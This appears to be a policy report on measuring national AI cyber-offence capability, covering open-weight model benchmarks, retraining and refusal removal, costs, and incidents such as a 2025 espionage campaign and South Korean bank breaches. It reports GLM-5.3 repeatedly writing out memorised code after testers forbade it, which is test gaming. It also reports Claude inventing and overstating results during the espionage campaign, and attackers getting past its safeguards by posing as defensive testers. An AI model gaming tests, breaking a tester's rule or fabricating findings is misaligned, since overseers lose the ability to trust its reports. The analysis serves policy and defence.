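This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne. The scenarios weren't identical, but somewhat easier tasks for Astra probably wouldn't explain the whole gap between 23% and 90%.

The cheating mentioned in Pogorelec's title happened in other tests and doesn't affect those three completed attacks. Irregular had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on a version of the original code that it remembered from training, which makes a planted flaw easier to spot. No rule forbade this at first. When Irregular prohibited writing out remembered code, the model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way.

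Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too. Its finding doesn't by itself favour either country, but it weakens any test in which models look for flaws in public code, because a spy agency looking for an unknown flaw in a foreign company's private software can't count on the model having read that software.

### The Japanese test that nearly went wrong

Japan's AI Safety Institute published the most recent of these tests on 30 October. It used all 41 ExploitBench flaws, with one attempt at each and up to 300 exchanges between the model and the harness. On its first run, GLM-5.3 captured an average of 0.61 out of 16 flags. GLM-5.2 had captured 2.80 with the same set-up, so the new model appeared to be much worse.

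The institute then read the logs. On 32 of the 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool, so it got no credit for anything it had built. The institute changed three settings in the harness, all of which concerned the model's reasoning: whether to send earlier reasoning back with the next request, whether to keep reasoning it had received in the model's context, and whether to switch on the reasoning mode explicitly. After the changes, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every flaw:

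| Model | First average (of 16 flags) | Average after the changes | Flaws where it reached the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | not rerun | 1 |

The original settings had lowered GLM-5.3's score by about 93% but GLM-5.2's by only 17%. If the institute had trusted its first result, it would have concluded that China's best open-weight model had got worse at writing exploits over the summer. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it couldn't tell which one had mattered.

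GLM-5.3 used seven of the eight flaws in the last column to run its own code, and with the eighth it only controlled which instruction ran next. Seven successes in 41 single attempts is 17%, reasonably close to Anthropic's 12%, which would predict about five successes. 日本時事新聞 reports an estimated cost of $679 for the whole run, or just under $100 for each of the seven exploits.

The institute warned that GLM-5.3 may have read about these known flaws in training.

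### Where the testers agree

| Tester | How it combined attempts | GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | probably an average | 21.4% | not yet released |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | probably pooled | 24% | not yet released |
| Z.ai, August | pooled over three runs | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI, September | best of three | | about 61% |
| Japan's institute, first settings | one attempt | 17.5% | 3.8% |
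| Japan's institute, new settings | one attempt | 21.0% | 52.1% |

Excluding the faulty Japanese run, all reported scores fall between 21% and 24% for GLM-5.2 and between 52% and 61% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai and Japan's institute, which give figures for both models, agree that the score more than doubled. Z.ai, Irregular and CAISI also agree that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading American models, but they disagree on the size of the gap and on whether to measure it in points, scenarios or months.

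This agreement is more convincing because the testers have different interests. Z.ai is selling a product and its own shares. CAISI noted that the company's market value had risen from $7 billion at its January listing to about $65 billion in July, despite 2025 revenue of only $105 million, and that it planned a second listing in Shanghai. Z.ai has also made generous claims before. It placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private software test. But Z.ai reported a lower score for GLM-5.3's exploit skill than CAISI did.

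Anthropic competes with Z.ai and loses sales when customers run a free model instead of Claude. A warning that the free model lacks safeguards helps Anthropic's business whether or not it is true, though CAISI and Irregular support at least the warning's claim about capability. Irregular may also gain customers from alarming results. CAISI works for a government that wants to be ahead of China, yet it put the American lead at only four months. Japan's institute has the least reason to favour either side, since it wants to help companies decide which flaws to patch first, and its corrected score is within three points of Z.ai's.

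### How the gap changed over the summer

In late July, the best open-weight model in the official tests was Kimi K3, which had failed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws. About five weeks later, anyone with the hardware could download a model that succeeded on roughly one attempt in eight, by Anthropic's count. Every state that relied on published models gained this ability at once, including those with no AI developers of their own. These states could now write exploits better than ordinary customers of Fable 5 could.

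Official findings lagged behind new model releases. On 2 October, Japan's institute reported that advanced exploit-writing skill had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although the weights of GLM-5.3 had by then been public for about a month. Its next report, four weeks later, described a very different situation.

Yet CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both lagged by about four months. Chinese and American developers had both improved a great deal. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 36 points in CAISI's July tests. In August, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by 24 points. Then OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, which put GLM-5.3 about 40 points behind, assuming that OpenAI used a comparable set of flaws. China would therefore have seemed to be catching up quickly in August and falling further behind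 by the autumn.

### Is six months still a safe assumption?

The House committees concluded from Anthropic's finding that a six-month lag was no longer a safe assumption. The available estimates for GLM-5.3 fall on both sides of six months:

| Evidence | GLM-5.3's lag |
|---|---|
| CAISI's assessment | about 4 months |
| Match with Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit test | 4 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
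| Irregular's long attacks | perhaps up to 8 months |

The second row covers the time from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3. The third comes from Barry. The last is an inference from Pogorelec, who reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 had progressed at least as far as GPT-5.2, it was at most about eight months behind on these tasks.

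The committees' conclusion is unproven as a claim about the average lag in hacking, but better supported as advice to defenders. A bank that expects to have six months to fix its systems will be too late if the skill that threatens it arrives in four. The lags are shortest in exploit writing, where an attacker can use a new patch to target everyone who hasn't installed it. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, but by Anthropic's exploit test it took a little over three.

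Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert took this as a reason to doubt calls for a ban on open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time to plan an intrusion, carry it out, get caught and have investigators work out which model helped. If a spy agency ran GLM-5.3 on its own servers, the developer would have no logs of that use for investigators to check.

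## Allowing for retraining after release

Testers usually score a model as its developer published it, but a state with a copy of the weights can change the model before using it. The state can remove the model's refusals, which lets the model use skills it already has, or train it further on hacking tasks, which may add new skills. It can also build a complete attack system from a retrained model, a specialised harness and private data, such as unpublished exploits. A state can make these changes to a closed model only with the developer's help.

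### Two experiments from 2025

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small budget and without outside help. They used a 32-billion-parameter open-weight coding model from Alibaba's Qwen series and eight GPU-hours on H100s, costing less than $36. They tested the agent on 36 puzzles from a competition for high school students. The unmodified agent solved 58% of them with one attempt at each. The best method raised this by more than 40%, to at least 81%.

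Most of that gain came without retraining. The best method let the agent rewrite its own instructions after each failure and try again, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt worked. The researchers also retrained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at other puzzles from the same competition. The retrained model did better than the original on the test puzzles, however many attempts it got. But when they trained it for twice as long on the same examples, its answers became less varied, so extra attempts helped it less.

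Retraining may matter more against real targets. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own machine, from those on which failed attempts have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker who gets only one chance has to improve the agent beforehand, and retraining is one way to do that.

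OpenAI assumed a much richer attacker when it was deciding whether to release gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave this attacker expert staff and at least $1 million of computing power, enough to retrain a model like gpt-oss but not to build one. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model practised on 264 hacking puzzles, and OpenAI kept a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test.

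The retrained model did slightly better on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. OpenAI also tried training gpt-oss to imitate a stronger internal model and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them.

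Wallace and colleagues think the gain was small because gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent. Most of its failures had little to do with security. For example, it misjudged how long commands would take or gave up on promising approaches too early. The Qwen model was older, probably had much less agent training, and faced easier puzzles. How much a state can gain from retraining therefore seems to depend on how much training the developer has already done.

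OpenAI presumably wanted to release the model, and its result helped justify doing so. However, the paper reports that the training set was small and contained no unknown flaws in real software, and that the harness was simple. The result is good evidence about one model and one fairly short training effort, but weak evidence that retraining never helps.

### Removing refusals

OpenAI also trained a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. This version kept its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. The training made no difference to the hacking results, because the original model had never refused those tasks.

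The House Homeland Security Committee report says that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for "a few thousand dollars in compute". The chairmen give this figure in their foreword without a calculation. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, warns that removing refusals from the largest models may not work and often makes the models worse. A state might have to try several times and test each result. But even at ten times the committee's figure, removing the safeguards would cost far less than running one copy of Kimi K3 for a year, which costs about $560,000.

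Developers have tried to make published models resist harmful retraining. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) explains why these defences wear away if the attacker keeps training, which a state with its own copy is free to do.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 allows for retraining after release. It calls its safeguard results "a lower bound" on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested misuse only through prompts. The bound does not cover how well the model hacks.

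How much retraining a model to remove refusals raises its hacking score depends on how often the model refuses. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A tester who counted refusals as failures would have put GLM-5.2 far ahead. Removing refusals would therefore add far more to Opus 4.7's score than to GLM-5.2's.

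### Larger training efforts in 2026

Small teams have since reported much larger gains than OpenAI did. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) describes how seven people at an independent laboratory trained three Qwen models, with 27 to 122 billion parameters, on 164,269 recorded attempts at coding and security tasks. Success rates rose by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym's known flaws and 10.49% on capture-the-flag puzzles. One of the models reached 63.24% on CyberGym and ranked tenth on its public leaderboard. GLM-5.3, at least six times as large as any of the three, scored 84.5% in Z.ai's own tests.

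Li and colleagues used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good examples, rather than reinforcement learning. Stronger models produced some of the examples. A state that wanted to repeat the work might therefore need access to a stronger model, or enough experts to write the hardest examples.

Even a small set of good examples can help a weak model. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a project that trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 walkthroughs of simulated break-ins. Its success rate on a test of such break-ins more than doubled, to 72.72%. Another project trained a 7-billion-parameter model that beat a 70-billion-parameter one on a test of reasoning about break-ins.

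Reinforcement learning could in principle go further, because the model can discover methods that aren't in any example. The main concern in the survey is that successes are too rare in realistic settings. If each attempted break-in costs $1, each success to learn from costs $10 for a model that succeeds once in ten attempts and $10,000 for one that succeeds once in 10,000. A state that starts with a stronger model therefore gets more from the same training budget.

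*Mastermind* (2026) reduces this problem by rewarding partial progress on CyberGym tasks as well as complete solutions. *Trident* (2026) trained a small model to attack simulated networks that other AI systems were defending. The trained model did substantially better than the same model with carefully written prompts, an advantage the paper calls "decisive". But this result comes from simulations, and there is little other work to compare it with. According to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026), a survey of more than 160 papers on AI agents in security found only eight that used reinforcement learning or a related method.

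The most important result from 2026 is that Z.ai, through post-training alone, more than tripled the number of exploit tasks its model GLM-5.3 could solve in two hours. OpenAI's finding that further training added little therefore doesn't apply to every model. But Z.ai was improving its own model with its own training software and data, and Li and colleagues, who were outsiders, worked with much smaller models. Neither case shows that an outside agency could improve a model the size of GLM-5.3 as much, although a well-funded one probably could.

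### Private data

Published experiments use puzzles, publicly known software flaws and simulated networks. A spy agency may also have stolen source code, plans of foreign networks, exploits that nobody else knows about, and records of its operators' earlier break-ins. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker could study a target, build a copy of it and train an agent on the copy. The agent would then be good at attacking that target, but public tests would not show this.

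The Chinese military's July 2026 request for DeepSeek in a cyber range could fit this approach, since a range gives an agent a place to practise and a way to check whether it succeeded. The request could equally be for training human staff.

The software around the model would add to the effect of retraining. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a harness with built-in expert knowledge that solved 157 ExploitGym tasks using GLM-5.3 without retraining. Z.ai's six-hour runs solved 130, although the conditions may have differed.

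Private data has drawbacks too. An agency may have only a few dozen records of any particular kind of operation, and old records may describe software that its targets no longer use. The agency may also hesitate to train a model on its most valuable exploits, because anyone who stole the model might be able to extract them.

### Versions for vetted users

Developers of closed models sometimes make the changes themselves. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's verification programme give approved customers hacking capabilities that the public doesn't get.

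The same model can score very differently with and without safeguards. CyberScoop reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in real open-source software without safeguards, but only 1% with them. Either figure would be a correct score for Opus 4.8, but which one applies to a state depends on whether that state has access to the model without safeguards.

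A developer could go further and train a separate model for a government on material the government supplied. Public scores for the ordinary model would then understate the cyber capability available to that government, and outsiders might not know the special version existed.

### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Reflection, an American developer, made the opposite choice with Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company excluded practical hacking material, such as collections of exploits and the source code of malware, from the training data. The company also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests.

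Reflection tested Beam on 50 challenges from Irregular, with up to 1,000 commands for each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. The two strongest open-weight models in the comparison each solved 31 of the 50. Beam did better than the other Western open-weight models but worse than the leading open-weight models overall.

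It is hard to tell how much the filtering contributed, because Reflection compared Beam with other companies' models, not with a version of Beam trained on the excluded material. Beam's results are also uneven. It missed five of the easy challenges, nearly all of which most models solved, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. Gaps in its knowledge could explain this, but so could refusals or chance. The report also says that filtering aimed at individual harms is still to come, so it is unclear how thorough the exclusion was.

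OpenAI has some evidence from biology that partial filtering does little. It roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's training, while o4-mini had the full amount. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests. Filtering may work even less well for hacking, because a model that is good at programming already has much of what it needs to write exploits, and Reflection built Beam for programming.

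In a comparison of states, a filtered model's score may understate its potential, because a state with its own collection of exploits and malware could retrain the model on the missing material. Wallace and colleagues expect no quick gains from doing this in biology, although they list it as something that might have raised their model's scores. Nobody has published the equivalent test for Beam. Reflection rates Beam's effect on cyber offence as "Limited", the lower end of its scale, but it bases that rating on tests of the released version.

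### Can a weaker state catch up by retraining?

A state that can't build a frontier model could download the best open-weight one, train it to hack and perhaps match the leader. The staff and data needed don't look prohibitive. Li and colleagues did their work with seven people. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used only 486 successful puzzle attempts for training, all produced by open-weight models. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) turned published puzzle solutions into simulated training sessions, so it didn't need working copies of the puzzles.

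The state would also need a good model to start from, which probably means a foreign one. The security company Orange Cyberdefense found that version 1.5 of Switzerland's Apertus was of limited use for attacks and significantly worse than other common open-weight models, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The model also failed too often to follow the required output format, which an automated attack depends on. A Swiss agency that wanted an attack tool would do better to retrain GLM-5.3.

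Computing power favours richer states more than the $36 experiment suggests. Reflection trained Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 GB300 GPUs, or about 7 million GPU-hours. Even at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for the older H100, this would cost $14 million. The training covered programming and many other skills, so a state interested only in hacking might need much less. But Beam was still improving when training ended, with no sign of a plateau. If hacking skill also keeps improving with more training, a state with 10,000 GPUs could make the same open-weight model considerably better at hacking than a state with 100 could.

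The leader can retrain too. Its agencies can start from the same open-weight model or, with a developer's help, from a better closed one. The leader also keeps improving while the follower retrains. If the leader is 20 points ahead and gains 3 points a month, a follower that gains 12 points from four months of retraining is still 20 points behind. The follower narrows the gap only if retraining adds more than the leader gains over the same period. This is possible, since OpenAI's experiment suggests that a model with extensive training has less left to gain.

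If the follower learns from the leader's models, a practice called distillation, it may also do better on ordinary tasks than on the hardest ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on exploits, though nobody has tested this directly.

### From benchmarks to operations

Retraining can raise a test score more than it raises the skill the test is meant to measure. The models that Li and colleagues trained improved more than twice as much on CyberGym as on puzzles. *Mastermind* uses CyberGym's own milestones as rewards. A model trained this way may score well on CyberGym without having become better at hacking in general, so a different test is needed to show whether it has.

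Real networks are harder to practise on. *PentestChain* (2026) reports that agents trained in simulated networks rarely do well on live machines, where software responds slightly differently. One earlier agent that had learned to choose exploits from a standard toolkit didn't work on targets outside its training. *A Red Teaming Framework* adds that such agents transfer poorly from one network layout to another.

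These warnings come mostly from agents that learned hacking almost from scratch. Language models have already learned a lot about software and can usually interpret unfamiliar error messages, so they may adapt better. Other testers confirmed GLM-5.3's improvement, but they used the same 41 browser flaws as Z.ai and had no defender watching. It is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a foreign ministry's network.

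### Reporting a range

A comparison should report three scores for each model: as released, with refusals or safeguards removed, and after retraining. The published evidence allows a rough version for a few models:

| Model and test | As released | Refusals or safeguards removed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, ExploitBench | 21–24% | probably about the same | 52–61% (as GLM-5.3) |
| Opus 4.8, reproducing known flaws | 1% | nearly 80% | unknown |
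| gpt-oss, professional-level puzzles | below o3 | about the same | slightly higher, still below o3 |

The most informative column differs from model to model. Removing safeguards accounts for nearly all the known difference in Opus 4.8's score, and retraining accounts for nearly all of it in GLM-5.2's. For gpt-oss, the score as released was already a good guide.

A retrained model's score means little unless the report describes who is assumed to have retrained it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers describe an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An entry might then read "66%, with ten engineers, $1 million of computing power, six months and no private data". Outsiders can't test a system built on secret data, so the report should list that system's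 score as unknown instead of treating the retrained model's score as a maximum.

The range for each model also gives a range for the gap between states. In this invented example, the leader has a closed model and the follower an open-weight one:

| | As released | Safeguards removed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's closed model | 20 | 70 | 76 |
| Follower's open-weight model | 50 | 54 | 66 |

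If both states had to use the publicly released versions, the follower would be ahead by 30 points. Without safeguards on either model, the leader would be ahead by 16, and if both states retrained, by 10. If the follower retrained and the leader only removed the safeguards, the leader would be ahead by 4. An analyst should report the first result along with the others unless they know that the leader's cyber agency has a special arrangement with the developer, which would rule it out.

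Testers who retrain only one country's model will get a misleading measure of the gap between the two countries' models. In its biology tests, OpenAI compared a retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models that it hadn't retrained, and acknowledged that the comparison understated what the other models could do.

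## Judging what a state can do with the models it has

A state with a mediocre model may be able to do more than a state with an excellent one if it has computers, trained operators and a way into its targets' networks, and the other state lacks one of these.

### What an operation needs besides the model

Computing power determines how many copies of a model an agency can run at once. The eight-GPU server that Yoneda tested could serve 90 users of a model about the size of GLM-5.3. If each agent uses as much capacity as one user, 1,000 agents need 12 servers, or 96 GPUs, and 100,000 agents need about 8,900 GPUs. Agents that work without a pause might need several times as many, but almost any government could still afford enough GPUs for 1,000 agents.

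National totals are much larger. *Red Lines* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States has more than ten times China's computing capacity if it exports no advanced chips. If the two countries together hold about 90% of the world's capacity, China has about 8% and all other countries share 10%. These totals matter a great deal for training models and serving millions of customers, but less for hacking, because 100,000 agents might need fewer GPUs than the 10,500 Reflection used to train Beam.

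A state with prior access to its targets may not need an exploit. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. Intruders used valid passwords and trusted connections between systems instead. AISI's simulated networks start the agent inside, so they don't test whether it can gain that first access.

Attackers also need infrastructure that hides them. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a Chinese contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. The group built QScan, which searched for vulnerable machines from many computers at once, and QTRouter, which relayed its traffic. Its employer's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA. QTFY operated from May 2018, years before AI agents could do such work, until June 2026. In August the US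 Justice Department seized the domains behind both tools, which shows that a state can suddenly lose infrastructure while keeping its model.

Legal authority affects how quickly an agency can act. *Red Lines* notes that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work. British intelligence agencies generally need a minister's approval to hack a foreign target. A two-week wait for approval matters little if the agency plans to read a ministry's email for two years, but it removes most of the benefit of an AI agent that can find and use a new flaw within hours.

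### What an attempt costs

AISI reports that its runs on short hacking tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, even with a limit of 50 million tokens. A full attack on its simulated company network costs more. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, puts the best run by Claude Opus 4.6, which used 100 million tokens, at about $80 and ten hours. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so the same number of tokens would cost about $400.

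An agency cares more about the cost of a success than the cost of an attempt:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version completed it in six. The table compares both versions with DeepSeek V4-Pro, for which it uses AISI's price of $1.19 per run and an invented success rate of one in a thousand.

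| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | $400 | 30% | $1,333 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | $400 | 60% | $667 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 0.1% (invented) | $1,190 |

A cheap model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would therefore cost less per success than the first version of Mythos Preview. Nobody has shown that V4-Pro succeeds even that often, and AISI's ten attempts were far too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero. If the true rate is zero, spending more on attempts would not produce a success.

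More computing power mainly lets an agency work faster. If each attempt takes ten hours, an agency needs more than a year to make 1,000 attempts with one copy of the model, but can make them overnight with 1,000 copies.

### Where repetition stops helping

Longer attempts bring diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with 10 million tokens and gains 8 points per doubling. It would succeed 44% of the time with 80 million tokens and 68% with 640 million. At Opus 4.6's price, an attempt at each of these budgets would cost $8, $64 and $512.

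Long tasks also take many more tokens. According to The Decoder, an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and billions for one that takes a week. AISI based this relationship on the fewest tokens that any agent needed for each task, so a typical agent would need more. At the speed and price of the Opus run, a billion tokens would take 100 hours and cost $800. Several billion would be cheap for a government but could take one agent weeks.

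Extra computing power also does little where feedback is missing or late, as it often is in espionage.

Defenders limit repetition even more. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that it gets the intruder thrown out for good. If neither happens, the intruder tries again. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + d). The table gives the result for two models whose success rates resemble those of Kimi K3 and the leading American models on AISI's network in July.

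| Chance of being thrown out per attempt | Weaker model, 10% success | Stronger model, 65% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 67% | 93% |
| 20% | 33% | 76% |

Repeated attempts erase the stronger model's lead on an undefended network, but most of the lead remains on a defended one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI attackers tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, which would put real networks in the lower rows.

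The weaker model may still be good enough if the agency doesn't mind which networks it gets into. With a 20% chance of being thrown out, it would get into about 33 of 100 similar networks. That would be enough for a thief who wants customer data from any bank, but poor odds for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built a harness around the company's coding agent and told the model it was doing defensive security testing.

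Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It studied the targets, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at a few decision points. Woodward and Rogoyski report that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The tools were mostly open source and unsophisticated, so the novelty was in how the attackers coordinated them and how many targets they pursued.

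If AI takes over a share s of the work and the operators' time is the bottleneck, a state's team can run roughly 1 / (1 − s) times as many operations as before. For a share of 80 to 90%, that is five to ten times as many. But Claude overstated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check them. If the checks take a tenth of the original workload, the team can run only 3.3 to 5 times as many.

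The number of operators still matters. A service with 400 operators and a fivefold gain can do the work of 2,000, while one with 40 operators and a tenfold gain can do the work of 400. The percentage also covers only tactical work, so it leaves out the time people spent choosing the targets and building the harness.

A ranking of domestic models would not have accounted for this campaign, because a Chinese group carried it out with an American model. Using that model let Anthropic see what the attackers were doing and cut them off. *Red Lines* points out that American defenders couldn't do this if the attackers ran a Chinese model on their own servers.

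### Attacks on Taiwan

Two reports from August 2026 suggest that attackers have begun to move to models they can run themselves, though the evidence is thinner. *Dark models* summarises an account by the Israeli security company Dream of an attack on Taiwan's government in early July. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an AI agent had attacked government agencies but did not name an attacker, and Dream couldn't determine which model the attackers had used.

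TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open-source models. This is the best public evidence that Chinese models already help Chinese state hackers do more. However, it measures attempts, and a group that makes twice as many attempts with an easily detected agent may not get into twice as many networks.

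### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker used AI to help steal customer data from several South Korean banks. The attacker targeted at least nine banks, according to Reuters (*South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent*, Claims Journal, 2026). Smalley (*South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, 2026) reports that the thefts affected at least 68,000 people across at least seven institutions. Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 of them, and Shinhan Bank about 25,000.

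CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the attacks to servers that the attacker had left partly open. Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) describes the attacker's tools. The main one was ARTEX, an open-source security-testing agent that a Chinese engineer had published earlier in the year. It ran on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Because Claude Code can run other companies' models, its use doesn't prove that the attacker used an Anthropic model in the break-ins.

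The case provides little evidence about the Chinese state. CrowdStrike linked the attacks to no known group and judged, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. In one session the attacker asked where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data, which a spy agency would have little reason to ask. Another session contained a draft CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in the Chinese province of Guangdong. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the same person had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. Police hadn't decided whether they were looking for one person or a group, and most of the 28 internet addresses they had found served to hide the attacker.

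The breaches are better seen as evidence of the minimum capability that open-weight models give everyone, though the House Homeland Security Committee calls them "an early warning" about Chinese models. If one person can rob several banks with free software and a small, cheap model, an intelligence service in almost any country can presumably do at least as much. Weak defences also contributed. One way in was a service that let brokers check on loan applications, and the head of South Korea's financial regulator admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

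South Korea's president concluded that AI lets people hack easily without specialised skills, but in a second case from the same month, the alleged ringleader's experience may have mattered as much as the AI did. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that police had identified seven suspects who allegedly used AI tools to hack 60 targets over about a year. The alleged ringleader had learned to hack at a security company, where he carried out mock attacks.

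ARTEX's developer stopped publishing its code after the bank attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Anyone who had already downloaded the code could keep using it, as with a published model.

### From a model's release to its first attack

The lag between two countries' models doesn't show how long the follower will take to mount an attack with the skill in question. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates the time other actors need to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model from the further time they need to use it effectively. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the job, since a model may be good enough to find flaws but not to run a whole intrusion.

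Commey assumes that each actor finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The expected wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If an actor has several independent routes, their rates are added together. Suppose a state could get an equivalent model through theft at a rate of 0.2 a year, distillation at 0.3 and a foreign open-weight release at 1.0. The total is 1.5, so the expected wait is eight months. If American companies shut down distillation completely, the total falls to 1.2 and the wait grows to ten months. The change is small because open-weight releases are the main route.

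In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 and ordinary defenders at 0.70, so after a year 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders still have none. Withholding a model would therefore hold back a larger share of defenders than of state-backed attackers. It would hold back opportunistic criminals most, because they have few alternatives, so Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything.

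These rates are assumptions. Treating them as constant and independent is also unrealistic, since a single decision in Beijing could stop several Chinese developers from publishing at once. It took about five months for GLM-5.3 to match Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits. With a rate of 0.95, a substitute would appear that quickly about a third of the time, so this one case isn't enough to tell whether the rate is right.

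A state can get a model before its rival but take longer to use it effectively. Say one state's agency gets a new model on the day its developer finishes it but needs 12 months to approve it, build a harness and train staff. Its rival gets an equally good model four months later and needs three months for the same work. The rival can attack after seven months, five months before the first state. *Red Lines* describes similar obstacles in China, where the military has to fit commercial models into old software and existing command structures.

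### Measuring against a threshold

*Red Lines* argues that the United States should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat even if a better American model exists. The paper warns that relative rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

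The report applies this to Cybench's hacking puzzles. It found that Chinese models such as GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking could do common, straightforward security work but needed human guidance for complex exploits. GPT-5 could do some of a mid-level operator's work on its own. *Red Lines* predicted that Chinese models would reach that level in 2026. They probably have, since Kimi K3 finished AISI's simulated break-in without help in July and GLM-5.3 wrote working browser exploits a few weeks later.

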